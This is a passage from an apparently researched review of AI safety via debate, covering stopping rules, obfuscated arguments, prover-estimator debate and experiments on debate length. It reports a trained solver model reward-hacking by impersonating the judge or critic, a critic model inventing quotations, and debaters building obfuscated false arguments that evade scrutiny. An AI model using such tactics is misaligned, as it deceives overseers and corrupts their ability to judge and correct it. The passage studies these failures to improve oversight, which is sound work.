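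Hubinger first says the process continues until the predictions stop changing, but the detailed algorithm ends when they converge "and/or the desired number of iterations has been reached". In the comments, Hubinger confirms that convergence is the intended condition. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) applies the same idea to language models that act as traders, whose arguments move a market price until it converges.

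The stopping rule matters because the predictor learns to predict the human's belief at the stopping point. One commenter pointed out that if training always stops after a fixed number of rounds, that belief could be almost arbitrary on questions the human needs much longer to think through.

Hubinger didn't know what the predictor would do with a question that takes longer to settle than any in its training. Hubinger guessed that if its objective really was to report where the human would end up, it might average over "exponentially distributed steps". An exponential distribution is the continuous version of Demski's random stopping, so a model might learn to treat the length as random even if nobody had made it so.

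In principle, convergence is strong evidence, because it means that the adversary has no argument left that would change the human's mind. But the human's predictions can also converge for bad reasons. Another commenter imagined an adversary whose first message misleads the human and persuades them to stop reading. The predictions then stop changing, and no later message can correct the mistake.

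On other questions, the human's belief may take a very long time to settle. Suppose the question is how many of 1,000 coins landed heads, and the adversary reveals one coin at a time. If the human assumes that half the unseen coins are heads, each new coin changes the estimate by half a head, until the last coin is revealed. An adversary whose reward covers several steps may also release information in tiny pieces to keep moving the human's opinion. Hubinger's proposal therefore depends on training the adversary to maximize only its reward for the current step.

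A dispute in the comments about adding a list of numbers bears on the problem with random stopping. A commenter argued that market making would need a number of arguments proportional to the list's length, because the human has no reason to trust the adversary's totals for each half, while debate needs only the logarithm. Hubinger replied that the human could trust the *predictor's* totals, since the predictor would already have learned to add shorter lists correctly. This reasoning works upwards from short lists, so it doesn't need a known number of remaining rounds.

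It does need every claim to rest on simpler ones, and the commenter doubted that ordinary arguments would. A predictor might use its false answer that 2 + 5 = 8 to support its false answer that 8 − 5 = 2, and then use 8 − 5 = 2 to support 2 + 5 = 8. In a debate of known length, N falls by one with each challenge even if the debaters' claims never get simpler.

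## Why surviving a long debate can still prove little

Christiano hoped that judges could draw stronger conclusions from silence as the remaining depth N grows. This works when the dispute is about a sum that a good opponent can check. It can fail if the judge makes mistakes about the final statements, or if Bob knows that a claim is false but can't find the error.

### Verdicts that change with each statement

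In the holiday debate, the judge favours Alaska after the first and third statements and Bali after the second and fourth. If an expedited passport really would arrive in time, Bali is the better answer, and a two-statement debate gives a better verdict than a three-statement one.

A fixed limit can't guarantee the ending that Irving and colleagues want, in which neither side expects another statement to change the judge's mind. Organisers could test a limit by extending some debates and checking whether the verdict changes, but they would have to alternate which side speaks last. If they compared only the verdicts after three and five statements, Alice would speak last both times, and the judge might choose her answer, Alaska, both times for that reason.

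Even perfect debaters eventually stop benefiting from extra rounds. In their work on how little a judge needs to read, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if the judge reads at most ℓ bits, a debate never needs more than 2^ℓ rounds, which is 1,024 rounds for a judge who reads ten bits. This is because the judge's reading rules can lead to only about 2^ℓ different places in the transcript. The debaters can skip any round outside those places, since an honest debater can imagine the opponent's reply and carry on.

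### When looking further ahead makes decisions worse

Around 1980, the computer scientist Dana Nau showed that in some games, a program chooses worse moves the further ahead it searches, an effect he called pathology. This happens because the program has to estimate who is winning in the positions where its search stops, and errors in those estimates can grow as it works back to the current move.

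Suppose the judge in a debate is wrong about any single statement 10% of the time, and Bob knows which mistakes the judge will make. Alice makes a true claim, and Bob has two possible objections, both unsound. He needs the judge to accept only one of them, so he wins with probability 1 − 0.9² = 19%. If the judge ruled on Alice's claim directly, the error rate would be only 10%. With ten unsound objections to choose from, Bob would win 65% of the time.

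The extra round helps against false claims. If one of Bob's two objections is sound, Alice wins only if the judge wrongly rejects it and rightly rejects the other, which happens 9% of the time. But suppose every statement has two possible replies and is sound only if both are unsound. If 38% of statements are sound, that proportion stays the same at every level, and the judge's overall error rate still rises from 10% with no replies to 11.7% with one level of replies and 14.1% with two.

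This calculation assumes that the judge is no better at assessing late statements than early ones. If the judge's error rate on the replies were 5%, one level of replies would reduce the overall error rate from 10% to 6%. The extra level helps only if the judge's error rate on the replies is below about 8.5%.

The calculation also assumes that the judge's errors are independent and that sound statements are distributed at random. Nau found that the effect disappeared in games where strong positions tend to lead to other strong positions. This tendency is a common explanation for why chess programs do benefit from searching deeper.

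The debate about eight numbers avoids the problem because it ends with a sum that the judge can always check. The holiday debate might not avoid it, because the judge may know no more about passport offices than about beaches. If so, a longer debate only gives the debaters more of the judge's mistakes to exploit.

### The long computation problem

Long debates can also fail when the judge makes no mistakes. Barnes and colleagues noticed this when they dropped the assumption that debaters have unlimited computing power.

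Suppose the question is whether any string of twenty 0s and 1s satisfies a complicated rule. Bob has a general argument that such a string must exist, but he can't name one. Alice says that none exists, because no string starting with 0 satisfies the rule and no string starting with 1 does either. At least one of her two claims about the starting digit is false, but Bob can't tell which, so he challenges one at random. Alice then splits that half of the strings in the same way. If only one string satisfies the rule, Bob has about a one in a million chance of reaching it after twenty challenges.

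The counting problem described earlier, in which Alice spreads her error evenly between the halves, shows how she can build such an argument deliberately. Suppose both debaters know that a large range contains exactly 500 of some object, but can only estimate the number in each half. Alice wants to defend a false total of 508:

1. She estimates that the halves contain 246 and 252, which add up to 498.
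2. Her false total is 10 higher, so she adds 5 to each estimate and claims 251 and 257.
3. Bob makes the same estimates, and both of her numbers look 5 too high to him. He has to challenge one at random.
4. Alice does the same with the half he challenges, until they reach a piece small enough to count exactly.

Alice's total contains eight errors, and with each challenge Bob gives up, on average, half of those that remain.

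| Splits | Errors expected in the disputed piece |
|---|---|
| 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 0.008 |

If the range needs ten splits, Alice's claim about the final piece is right more than 99% of the time, so even a perfect judge almost always declares her the winner. In general, Bob will probably find no error if the number of splits is much larger than the base-2 logarithm of the number of errors, which is 3 for eight errors. Stopping after three splits wouldn't help him, because the disputed piece would still be too large to count.

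A judge who sees Alice's total survive all ten levels should therefore become only slightly more confident that it is true. If a true total always survives and this false one survives at least 99.2% of the time, survival multiplies the odds that her total is true by at most 1.008. In the earlier illustration, where each level halved a false statement's chance of escaping, surviving ten levels multiplied the odds by 1,024.

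Bob could catch Alice by repeating the debate and choosing pieces at random each time. If eight of the 1,024 pieces each contained an error, he would need about 294 debates for a 90% chance of finding one.

### Obfuscated arguments

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that people could construct similar arguments in ordinary language, in debates about physics problems. They called these obfuscated arguments, meaning false arguments so large that neither debater can find the flaw, even if both know that one exists. Barnes and Christiano had solved several other problems with debate by changing the rules, but had no solution to this one.

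*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with a number that is the product of two very large primes. A fast test can show that the number isn't prime without finding its factors. Alice claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges and says that none of the ranges contains one. Bob knows that she is wrong about at least one range, but to find out which, he would have to factor the number. A widely used encryption system relies on how difficult this is.

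Barnes and Christiano also gave a recipe for obfuscating other false claims. Suppose Alice wants to argue that a shop made a profit when it made a loss, and neither debater knows how many items it sold. She makes two claims:

- The shop sold more than 10,000 items.
- If it sold more than 10,000 items, it made a profit.

The second claim is false if the shop sold more than 10,000 items, and the first is false otherwise. Bob knows about the loss, but if he thinks both cases are equally likely, he can only guess which claim to challenge. Alice can then support each claim with two more in a similar way. After ten levels, she has 1,024 claims, exactly one of them false, and Bob can't tell which.

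The recipe may not work for every false claim. Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Barnes said the recipe could plausibly fail under fairly weak assumptions about how the debaters' knowledge is structured. For example, Bob might know enough about shops to find the second claim much less likely than the first.

When the recipe does work, greater depth makes Bob's failure less informative. With N levels of splitting, the argument has 2^N final claims, and Bob reaches the false one with probability (1/2)^N. The table compares this with the earlier illustration.

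| N | Final claims | Chance that Bob reaches the flaw | Odds multiplied by survival in the earlier illustration | Odds multiplied by survival if Bob has to guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 25% | 4 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 8 | 12.5% | 8 | 1.14 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.1% | 1,024 | 1.001 |

A judge can't count on obfuscated arguments being rare, because Alice chooses her own arguments, and if obfuscated ones win, training will teach her to use them more often. Brown-Cohen and colleagues think training is likely to produce this tactic in some settings, since people discovered it without being asked to look for it.

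The judge can't reject every large argument either, because some true answers need one, and a dishonest opponent can always say that it must contain a flaw somewhere. Checking one claim at random rarely helps, because a claim from Alice's 1,024 will almost certainly be right, as any claim from a true argument would be.

### Writing out the whole argument

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras introduced doubly-efficient debate in 2024. Alice writes out every step in a form that a human could judge, as she could with the partial sums of the list, and Bob points to a mistake. This avoids obfuscation because the debaters never zoom in.

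If Alice's argument about the shop has 1,024 claims, Bob can check them all instead of guessing which branch contains the false one, provided that each is simple enough to check on its own. And Alice can't argue that a 600-digit number has no factors by listing every possible factor, because she could never finish the list.

The drawback is again the amount of writing required. In a debate about a large piece of software, the AI that wrote it would have to explain every part in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. An honest debater with a good but very long argument may be unable to write it down.

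### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues try to follow a single path through the argument, as the original form of debate does, without requiring Bob to find the flaw. In prover-estimator debate, Bob, the estimator, says how likely each of Alice's claims is to be true, and Alice, the prover, has to show that one of his probabilities is wrong.

The debate has a fixed depth d. Before it begins, Alice answers yes or no, and Bob gives the probability that the answer is yes. Each round then has four steps:

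1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. She breaks the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. If these imply a different probability for the current claim from the one he gave before, Alice gains points if she predicted the direction of the difference and loses points if she got it wrong.
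4. Alice chooses the subclaim for the next round.

When no depth remains, human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities. Alice scores according to how far Bob's last estimate was from the truth, and Bob loses whatever she gains.

Suppose Alice splits an obfuscated argument into four parts, splits each part into four, and then does so once more, giving 64 final claims, one of which is false. If Bob had to choose which part to challenge, he would lose 63 debates out of 64. As the estimator, he can say that the main claim is false and that each of the four parts has a 75% chance of being true. He raises this probability to 15/16 for each part after the second split and 63/64 after the third.

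Alice can say that his last estimate is too low. She then gains 1/64 of a point in 63 of 64 debates but loses 63/64 of a point in the other, so her average gain is zero. She also can't profit from a flaw she can't locate.

Bob could try the same trick against an honest Alice, so the rules also need to reward her for a true answer. She receives a bonus at the start if her answer matches a random draw from Bob's initial probability. If Bob lies about that probability, he must either contradict himself in a later round or disagree with the human at the end. The points at stake grow each round by a factor called ρ (rho), so what he loses when Alice exposes the contradiction outweighs what he gained by lying:

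points at stake with N levels left = 1/ρ^N

With ρ = 2 and a depth of three, the rounds are worth 1/8, 1/4, 1/2 and finally 1 point, and the initial bonus is worth 1/16. The organisers can't set these values without knowing how many rounds remain, so the scoring requires a known length.

### The stability condition

Honest Alice can collect her reward only if small errors in Bob's probabilities for the subclaims can't add up to a large error in the main claim. Suppose all 64 of her final claims are true, but Bob gives the same estimates as before and says the main claim is false. She loses the 1/16-point bonus and gains only 1/64 of a point, because his last estimate is wrong by only that much. Her score is then hard to distinguish from a liar's average of zero.

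Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require honest arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being misjudged, the chance of reaching the wrong conclusion is at most:

ρ × ε

The judge needs on the order of ρ^d debates to learn much from the scores about Alice's honesty. The table applies this to an argument in which each claim splits into three subclaims, over ten levels, giving 3^10 = 59,049 final claims.

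| How the subclaims support the claim | ρ | Order of debates needed, ρ^10 |
|---|---|---|
| All three must be true, and are | 3 | 59,049 |
| Any two are enough, and exactly two are true | 2 | 1,024 |
| Any two are enough, and all three are true | 1.5 | 58 |

When every subclaim is essential, the protocol does no better than checking the whole argument. For example, a computation split into halves is right only if both halves are. A computation of a million steps needs about twenty such splits, and with ρ = 2 it needs on the order of a million debates. Stable arguments are more common where many pieces of evidence support the same conclusion. If two thirds of published studies find that a drug works and the question is what most studies find, ρ is 4. If 90% find that it works, ρ is 2.25.

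For questions without a stable argument, prover-estimator debate rejects true answers along with false ones. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol still doesn't reward lying. They suggest that debaters could prove mathematical claims in a form that software can check, and use prover-estimator debate only for claims that depend on uncertain evidence.

### What the theorem guarantees

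The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues has two parts. If Alice knows the right answer to every subclaim and has a stable argument, she can score at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, whatever Bob does. And for any strategy Alice might use, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average score to:

P(Alice's answer is right) / ρ^(d+1) + η

η (eta) is a margin that Bob can shrink with more computing power. With ρ = 2 and a depth of three, honest Alice averages at least 0.063 points. If she is right only half the time, Bob can limit her average to about 0.031 points plus η.

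The difference between these scores shrinks by a factor of ρ with each extra level, so the margin must shrink too. Under the theorem's bound, Bob's computation grows with 1/η², so each level multiplies it by at least ρ², or 16 when ρ is 4. Breaking each claim into more parts would reduce the depth, but going from four parts to eight multiplies the bound by 8,192.

The theorem also doesn't show how to train Bob. Its proof constructs his strategy by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has during training. The proof shows that a good strategy of limited size exists, but not whether ordinary training would find it.

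An earlier version of the theorem defined stability incorrectly. The corrected version, from July 2026, limits how often each subclaim can be wrong and allows the errors to be related in any way.

### Replies and a first test

Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post in 2025, Barnes praised the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Barnes said that organisers could always have avoided being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was doing this without also rejecting honest arguments that are large and fragile, which the new protocol still rejects. Irving agreed with Barnes's overall assessment.

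Another commenter asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes both have the same abilities, as two copies of one model would. If Alice is stronger, she can steer the debate away from flaws that only she can see, so the judge can't rely on Bob's probabilities or his silence.

Evidence can also look stronger than it is when several sources share a mistake. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, a forum post whose author said that no expert had checked it, examines a method from the first version of the theory that combined independent pieces of evidence by majority vote. If one hidden assumption makes every piece wrong at once, adding more pieces doesn't reduce the risk. The corrected definition of stability allows for such shared errors, but it no longer guarantees that extra evidence will make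 the conclusion more reliable than the individual pieces.

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play the two roles in debates about long reading passages. The models settled into uninformative strategies or exploited the estimator's weaknesses. Both players were copies of a small, one-billion-parameter model, and some of the untrained estimator's apparently perfect scores came from debates in which it hadn't given a valid probability. Guan and Hou argue that the failure isn't just a matter of scale, but a test on such a small model is weak evidence about what larger ones would learn. They also trained the estimator on correct answers supplied by stronger models, which should have made its task easier than the theory requires.

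### Many debates instead of one long one

Li and colleagues cover the same class of stable problems with the protocol described earlier, in which Bob can win by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to small errors. Otherwise, he picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities he calculates from the structure of her argument, so he doesn't need to know where the flaw is.

Their guarantee applies to each question, whereas the theorem for prover-estimator debate covers only an average over many questions. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy, whatever the other does, but in prover-estimator debate Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, so the organisers would have to keep retraining him as hers changes.

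If Alice's answer is false, Bob catches her in a single debate with probability at least:

1/ρ^d

With ρ = 4 and a depth of three, this is one in 64. A judge may therefore learn very little from seeing Alice survive one such debate, but after she survives 300, the judge can multiply the odds that she is right by at least 113. At a depth of four, 300 debates might multiply the odds by only 3. The extra level is still worthwhile if the judge couldn't check the claims at depth three, but the organisers then need about four times as many debates for equally strong evidence.

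Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it can only use human judgement by asking questions and receiving answers. When the most stable argument available has sensitivity ρ at each level, finding a flaw takes on the order of ρ^d questions. A protocol that needs fewer questions would have to use some further knowledge of how people reach their judgements.

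## What experiments show about the number of rounds

In experiments with AI debaters, the first critique of an answer usually helps the judge more than anything the debaters say afterwards. Further rounds have helped a few weak judges, but they have often made no difference or made the verdicts worse. Most of these experiments compare a short debate with a longer one. That changes several things at once, so the results are only weak evidence of how knowing the length affects a debate.

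### Training with one, two or three statements

The researchers behind *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, most of them at Google DeepMind, trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems in three formats:

- **A:** Alice gives a solution, and the judge decides whether her answer is correct.
- **AB:** Bob criticises the solution before the judge decides.
- **ABA:** Alice then replies to Bob's critique.

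One model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class played both debaters, Alice and Bob. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not updated during training and could solve about 67% of the test problems alone. It gave eight independent verdicts on each debate. Alice's reward was the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob received the rest.

Without a critic, Alice learned to fool the judge by adding commentary to her solutions in which she pretended to be the judge or Bob. She was doing this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell.

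With Bob's critique, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic, and stayed near its peak as training continued. A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so the critique closed about 45% of the gap.

The third statement helped only when the judge was weaker. In preliminary tests with the ordinary judge, ABA was no better than AB. The researchers then stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than fifty words. With this weakened judge, verdicts stayed reliable longest under ABA, then AB, then A. Alice was also most accurate under ABA and least accurate under A. Under ABA, she became almost as accurate as she had under AB with the ordinary judge.

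Bob's behaviour suggests why a rebuttal might help. With the weakened judge, he often invented quotations from Alice's solution or falsely claimed that she had misread the question. Under ABA, Alice could correct him, and the judge paid more attention to the mathematics. But she also used her rebuttals to accuse Bob in capital letters, so the debates were not obviously more honest.

The third statement also let Alice speak last, as Bob had under AB. In the four-statement debates described earlier, the critic spoke last, and the judge rejected a growing number of correct solutions. An extra statement therefore seemed to help when it let the solver speak last and to hurt when it let the critic speak last. The two experiments used different models and problems, so they can't show how much of the difference came from turn order.

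Longer formats also train the solution less often. In each ABA game, the model learned from only one of the three statements, which the researchers picked at random. The model therefore learned from Alice's solution in about a third of the games, compared with half under AB and all under A. A longer debate has to improve the judge's verdicts enough to make up for this.

### Taking the rebuttals away

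In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested rebuttals without training any of the participants. A proposer wrote a solution, and a critic decided whether to agree with it and explained why. Both then gave simultaneous speeches in each of two rounds. The judge assessed each solution once after reading the whole debate and once after reading only the solution and the critic's opening.

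The table gives the results, including those for the mathematics problems that *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) added. The scores are macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to the judge's performance on right and wrong solutions.

| Task | Debaters and judge | Solution only | With the critic's opening | Full debate | Change from rebuttals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.896 | 0.906 | +0.010 |
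| Logic | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.761 | 0.773 | +0.012 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.661 | 0.846 | 0.833 | −0.013 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.789 | 0.773 | 0.791 | +0.018 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.752 | 0.739 | −0.013 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, 35B | 0.641 | 0.709 | 0.690 | −0.019 |
| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, 20B | 0.750 | 0.727 | 0.746 | +0.019 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.625 | 0.575 | −0.050 |

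Rebuttals raised the score in four cases and lowered it in four, with an average change of less than half a point out of 100. In the first three rows, the critic's opening raised the score by 14 to 18.5 points, and the judge gave the same verdict with or without rebuttals 94–99% of the time.

The critic's opening helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked what the critic said. Weaker judges often just summarised the opening. On the code problems, the gpt-oss judge checked the solution for itself in 67% of its correct verdicts when it saw no critique, but in only 16% when it saw the critic's opening.

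With rebuttals, that figure rose to 31%, and for the weakest Qwen judge from 25% to 53%. These estimates come from small samples, and neither judge's score improved by much, but they fit the finding that a rebuttal made the weakened Gemini judge pay more attention to the mathematics. A weak judge may need to see the debaters disagree in detail before it checks anything.

Extra speeches also led one judge to make new mistakes. In some debates about code, both debaters agreed that a solution was correct. The judge accepted the solution when it read only the openings, but when it read the full debate, it invented counterexamples, often with arithmetic errors, and rejected the solution. Under Christiano's rule, the judge should have become more confident when the critic had more chances to object and still agreed. When Elasky and colleagues gave the judge simpler instructions, it scored 0.847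 with either full debates or openings alone.

These results may not apply to debates in which the critic always benefits from a rejection. A commenter on "When does debate help a weak judge?" objected that its format was just a "scaffolded grader" and not adversarial debate, and Elasky and colleagues agreed that it wasn't adversarial. An untrained critic who may agree with the proposer gives the proposer less to rebut than the Bob who learned to invent quotations. They also limit their claim to verdicts on individual answers, since rebuttals might still be useful for training.

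### More text and more scrutiny

A longer debate gives the judge more to read and an opponent more chances to expose a mistake. Elasky and colleagues partly separated these effects by using consultancy, in which the proposer gives extra speeches and nobody answers them.

On the mathematics problems, these one-sided speeches lowered the judge's score by 7 to 11 points compared with reading the solution alone. On code and logic, their effect ranged from a loss of about one point to a gain of five. More text can therefore make a judge perform worse when nobody challenges it.

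More one-sided advice didn't replace the critic either. On the code problems, adding a second independent consultant raised the larger Qwen judge's score by 2.1 points, which could have been chance, and lowered the smaller judge's score by 5.6 points. The critic's opening had raised the larger judge's score by 18.5 points.

Arcadia Alignment tried another control in its simulated training, which picks the best of many sampled statements. It compared a solution alone, a solution with a critique, and a solution with a critique and a rebuttal on 28 programming problems, visual puzzles and formal proofs. With no critic, selecting the programs the judge liked best lowered accuracy. Adding a critique removed this effect, and adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programs and puzzles, but not on the proofs.

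The researchers then gave the proposer a larger thinking budget, matched to the longest combined critique and rebuttal. Debate still did better on the programs and puzzles, while extra thinking did better on the proofs. This suggests the benefits on the first two tasks didn't come just from generating more text. But the extra thinking improved the solution without giving the judge more arguments to read, so the control doesn't isolate the effect of scrutiny.

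One of the researchers' published examples also shows how hard it is to recognise useful scrutiny. A program uses a formula for the average number of steps a random walker takes to visit every point on a tree. For a small tree with two points joined to a centre, where the walker starts, the formula gives 6. One critic says the correct answer is 4, and the researchers treat this as a successful counterexample.

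The critic is right that the formula fails but gives the wrong answer. The correct answer is 5, because the walker takes one step to reach the first point and then needs four more, on average, to reach the other. The judge's estimate of the probability that the program was correct still fell to zero, compared with 59% after a critique that found no counterexample. An accurate rebuttal could have exposed the critic's mistake and persuaded the judge to accept a faulty program.

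### Discussions between AI agents

Many papers use "debate" in a different sense, for a discussion in which several AI agents try to agree on an answer. The agents usually aren't rewarded for refuting each other, and a majority vote often decides the final answer. These studies measure the effect of further discussion more directly than the effect of a possible attack by an opponent.

Experiments vary in how many rounds they find useful. *When Order Matters* (2026) had three agents discuss 50 graduate-level science questions. Most of the improvement came between the first and fourth rounds, and the agents' level of agreement also stopped changing at about that point. In *Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (2025), two models exchanged feedback for one to five rounds and reached their highest accuracy, 79.7%, after one round. With more rounds, one of the models sometimes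 got stuck in a loop.

*Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) found similarly mixed results across the field. In one study it covers, accuracy declined slightly as rounds increased, then suddenly improved between the ninth and tenth. Many studies stop at three or four rounds, so they couldn't detect such a late change.

A second round can also hurt in debates with a judge. In *MADRAG* (2026), an advocate and a skeptic argue about the quality of an essay before a judge scores it. Adding a second round sharply reduced the judge's agreement with the reference scores. The researchers suspect that longer exchanges go off topic and introduce contradictions far apart in the text, which the judge must reconcile.

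Some comparisons between short and long debates mainly reflect the difficulty of the questions. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), debates that reached agreement after one round were usually right, while longer ones accounted for most of the failures. Agents can agree quickly on an easy question, so the length of these debates depends partly on how hard the question was. Stopping a debate on a hard question after one round wouldn't necessarily make its answer more reliable.

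The same study found that agents became more confident during a debate even when they were wrong. Their confidence rose by about 10.5 points in debates that ended with a wrong answer and 5.5 points in those that ended with a right one. A judge who took growing confidence as a sign that a claim had survived scrutiny would tend to trust the wrong answers more.

Speaking order also affects these discussions, but the advantage doesn't always go to the same position. *Key Decision-Makers in Multi-Agent Debates* (2025) found that agents who spoke later had more influence on the outcome, and its "Truth Last" order beat the standard arrangement as the number of rounds increased. "When Order Matters" is about a bias towards the first speaker. In "MADRAG", the judge did better when the advocate spoke before the skeptic. Organisers who want to measure the effect of length therefore have to balance the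 speaking order separately for each format.

### Earlier experiments

The first experiment on debate length was Irving and colleagues' 2018 pixel game. Without a debate, the image classifier that served as judge identified 48.2% of digits from four randomly chosen pixels and 59.4% from six. In debates against a liar who had to commit to a digit, the honest debater won 85.2% of the time with four pixels and 88.9% with six.

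These figures exaggerate the benefit of debate, because once the liar has named a digit, the classifier only has to choose between two candidates instead of ten. The version in which the liar could adapt gives a fairer comparison:

| Pixels shown | Classifier with random pixels | Honest wins when the liar can adapt | Advantage of debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 11.5 points |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 15.0 points |

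Two more pixels raised the classifier's accuracy by 11.2 points when pixels were chosen at random without a debate, and raised the honest debater's win rate by 14.7 points when the debaters chose them. Much of the benefit of longer debates may therefore have come from seeing more of the image, although random and deliberately chosen pixels aren't equally informative. The classifier also couldn't infer anything from a debater's failure to reveal a pixel, so this experiment doesn't test whether silence becomes stronger evidence as the game gets longer.

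Early experiments with human debaters and judges were less successful. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tested one-turn and then two-turn debates on difficult reading-comprehension questions. Neither length significantly improved the judges' accuracy, according to *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Two turns may be too few for people to settle a dispute about a long passage.

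In the 2023 paper *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, debate worked with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4 as the debater. The judge chose the length, so the longer debates may simply have been the harder ones, as in the discussions that ended in agreement.

In 2024, two larger studies with AI debaters reached different conclusions. Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the debaters could read a passage and the judge couldn't. Zachary Kenton and colleagues mostly studied questions where the judge could see everything, and found weak effects or none. Elasky and colleagues note that debate's advantage on reading questions shrinks once the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the advantage came from quoting evidence the judge lacked. When the judge can't see the passage, an extra round could improve the verdict just by allowing another quotation.

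### What the debaters knew about the end

None of these experiments varies only what the participants know about the debate's length, and there may be no published experiment that does. They differ in how much the debaters could plan for the end.

In the pixel game, the debaters chose each move by searching ahead to the end of the game, so they effectively knew its length. In "Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts", the debaters knew that the judge would stop the debate but not when.

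The DeepMind researchers didn't tell their debaters the number of statements in the instructions. But each training run used a single format, so the model could learn from experience whether anyone would reply to a critique. The researchers described the format to the judge and, under ABA, told it to ignore who spoke last. That may reduce the advantage of speaking last, but it also discourages the judge from discounting a final claim because nobody had a chance to answer it.

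Arcadia Alignment gave its critic instructions that don't mention a rebuttal, so individual critiques weren't written to exploit the absence of a reply. But the researchers' selection method could still favour critiques that did well without one. Elasky and colleagues waited until the debate was over, then removed the rebuttals from what the judge read. The debaters couldn't have adapted their openings to a shorter debate, so the comparison measures only what rebuttals add for the judge.

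Knowing the length may matter less if debaters are bad at judging their own position. Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 three-round debates between language models and asked each model privately how likely it was to win. Average confidence rose from 72.9% after the opening to 77.7% after the rebuttal and 83.3% after the final speech. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended at least 75% sure of winning.

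Christiano's rule depends on debaters choosing their challenges well. A debater who expects to win every argument may use up the available depth on hopeless challenges. The judge then can't conclude much from her choice to continue, although a statement that even she didn't challenge might deserve more trust. The models in this experiment hadn't been trained to debate, and repeated losses might make them more realistic about their chances.

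### Changing only what they know

An experiment on known length would have to keep the number of rounds and the word limits the same while changing what the participants know. It would also need debaters with experience of different lengths, since a model that always trained on three rounds would expect three whatever the organisers told it. One possible design has four steps:

1. The organisers train two copies of a model on the same questions. Before each debate, they draw its length at random, with a one in three chance of stopping after each round.
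2. One copy learns the length before it begins. The other knows only the chance of stopping.
3. Each copy then debates itself on new questions with known answers. All of these debates last three rounds, but only the first copy knows this.
4. Two copies of the judge assess every debate. One sees how many rounds remained after each statement and whether the debaters knew. The other sees only the statements.

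All the debates would allow the same amount of text and the same number of replies. Any consistent difference between the two groups of debates would then come from how the debaters used their knowledge of when the debate would end. The two judges would read identical debates, so any difference between their verdicts would come from what they knew about the remaining rounds.

Demski's objection implies that the first copy will make more false claims in the third round, and that the judge without the round numbers will believe more of them. Christiano's reply implies that the judge with the numbers will discount those claims. He also expects debaters who know the length to choose arguments that fit it, which could lead to better verdicts overall even if a few debates contain a lie in the last round.

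The organisers should record errors in each round as well as the final verdicts. If a known length increased lying at the end but also helped honest debaters finish their arguments, the two effects could leave the judge's accuracy unchanged.

An experiment would need about 1,100 debates in each group to have an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the judge's accuracy rose from 75% to 80%. Using the same questions for both groups could reduce that number. Arcadia Alignment's 28 questions would be far too few, but Elasky and colleagues ran each format on 976 programming problems, so an experiment of roughly this size is already practical. It would take more resources to train the two copies than to run the debates, and the training would have to be repeated several times to make sure that any difference didn't come from chance in a single run.
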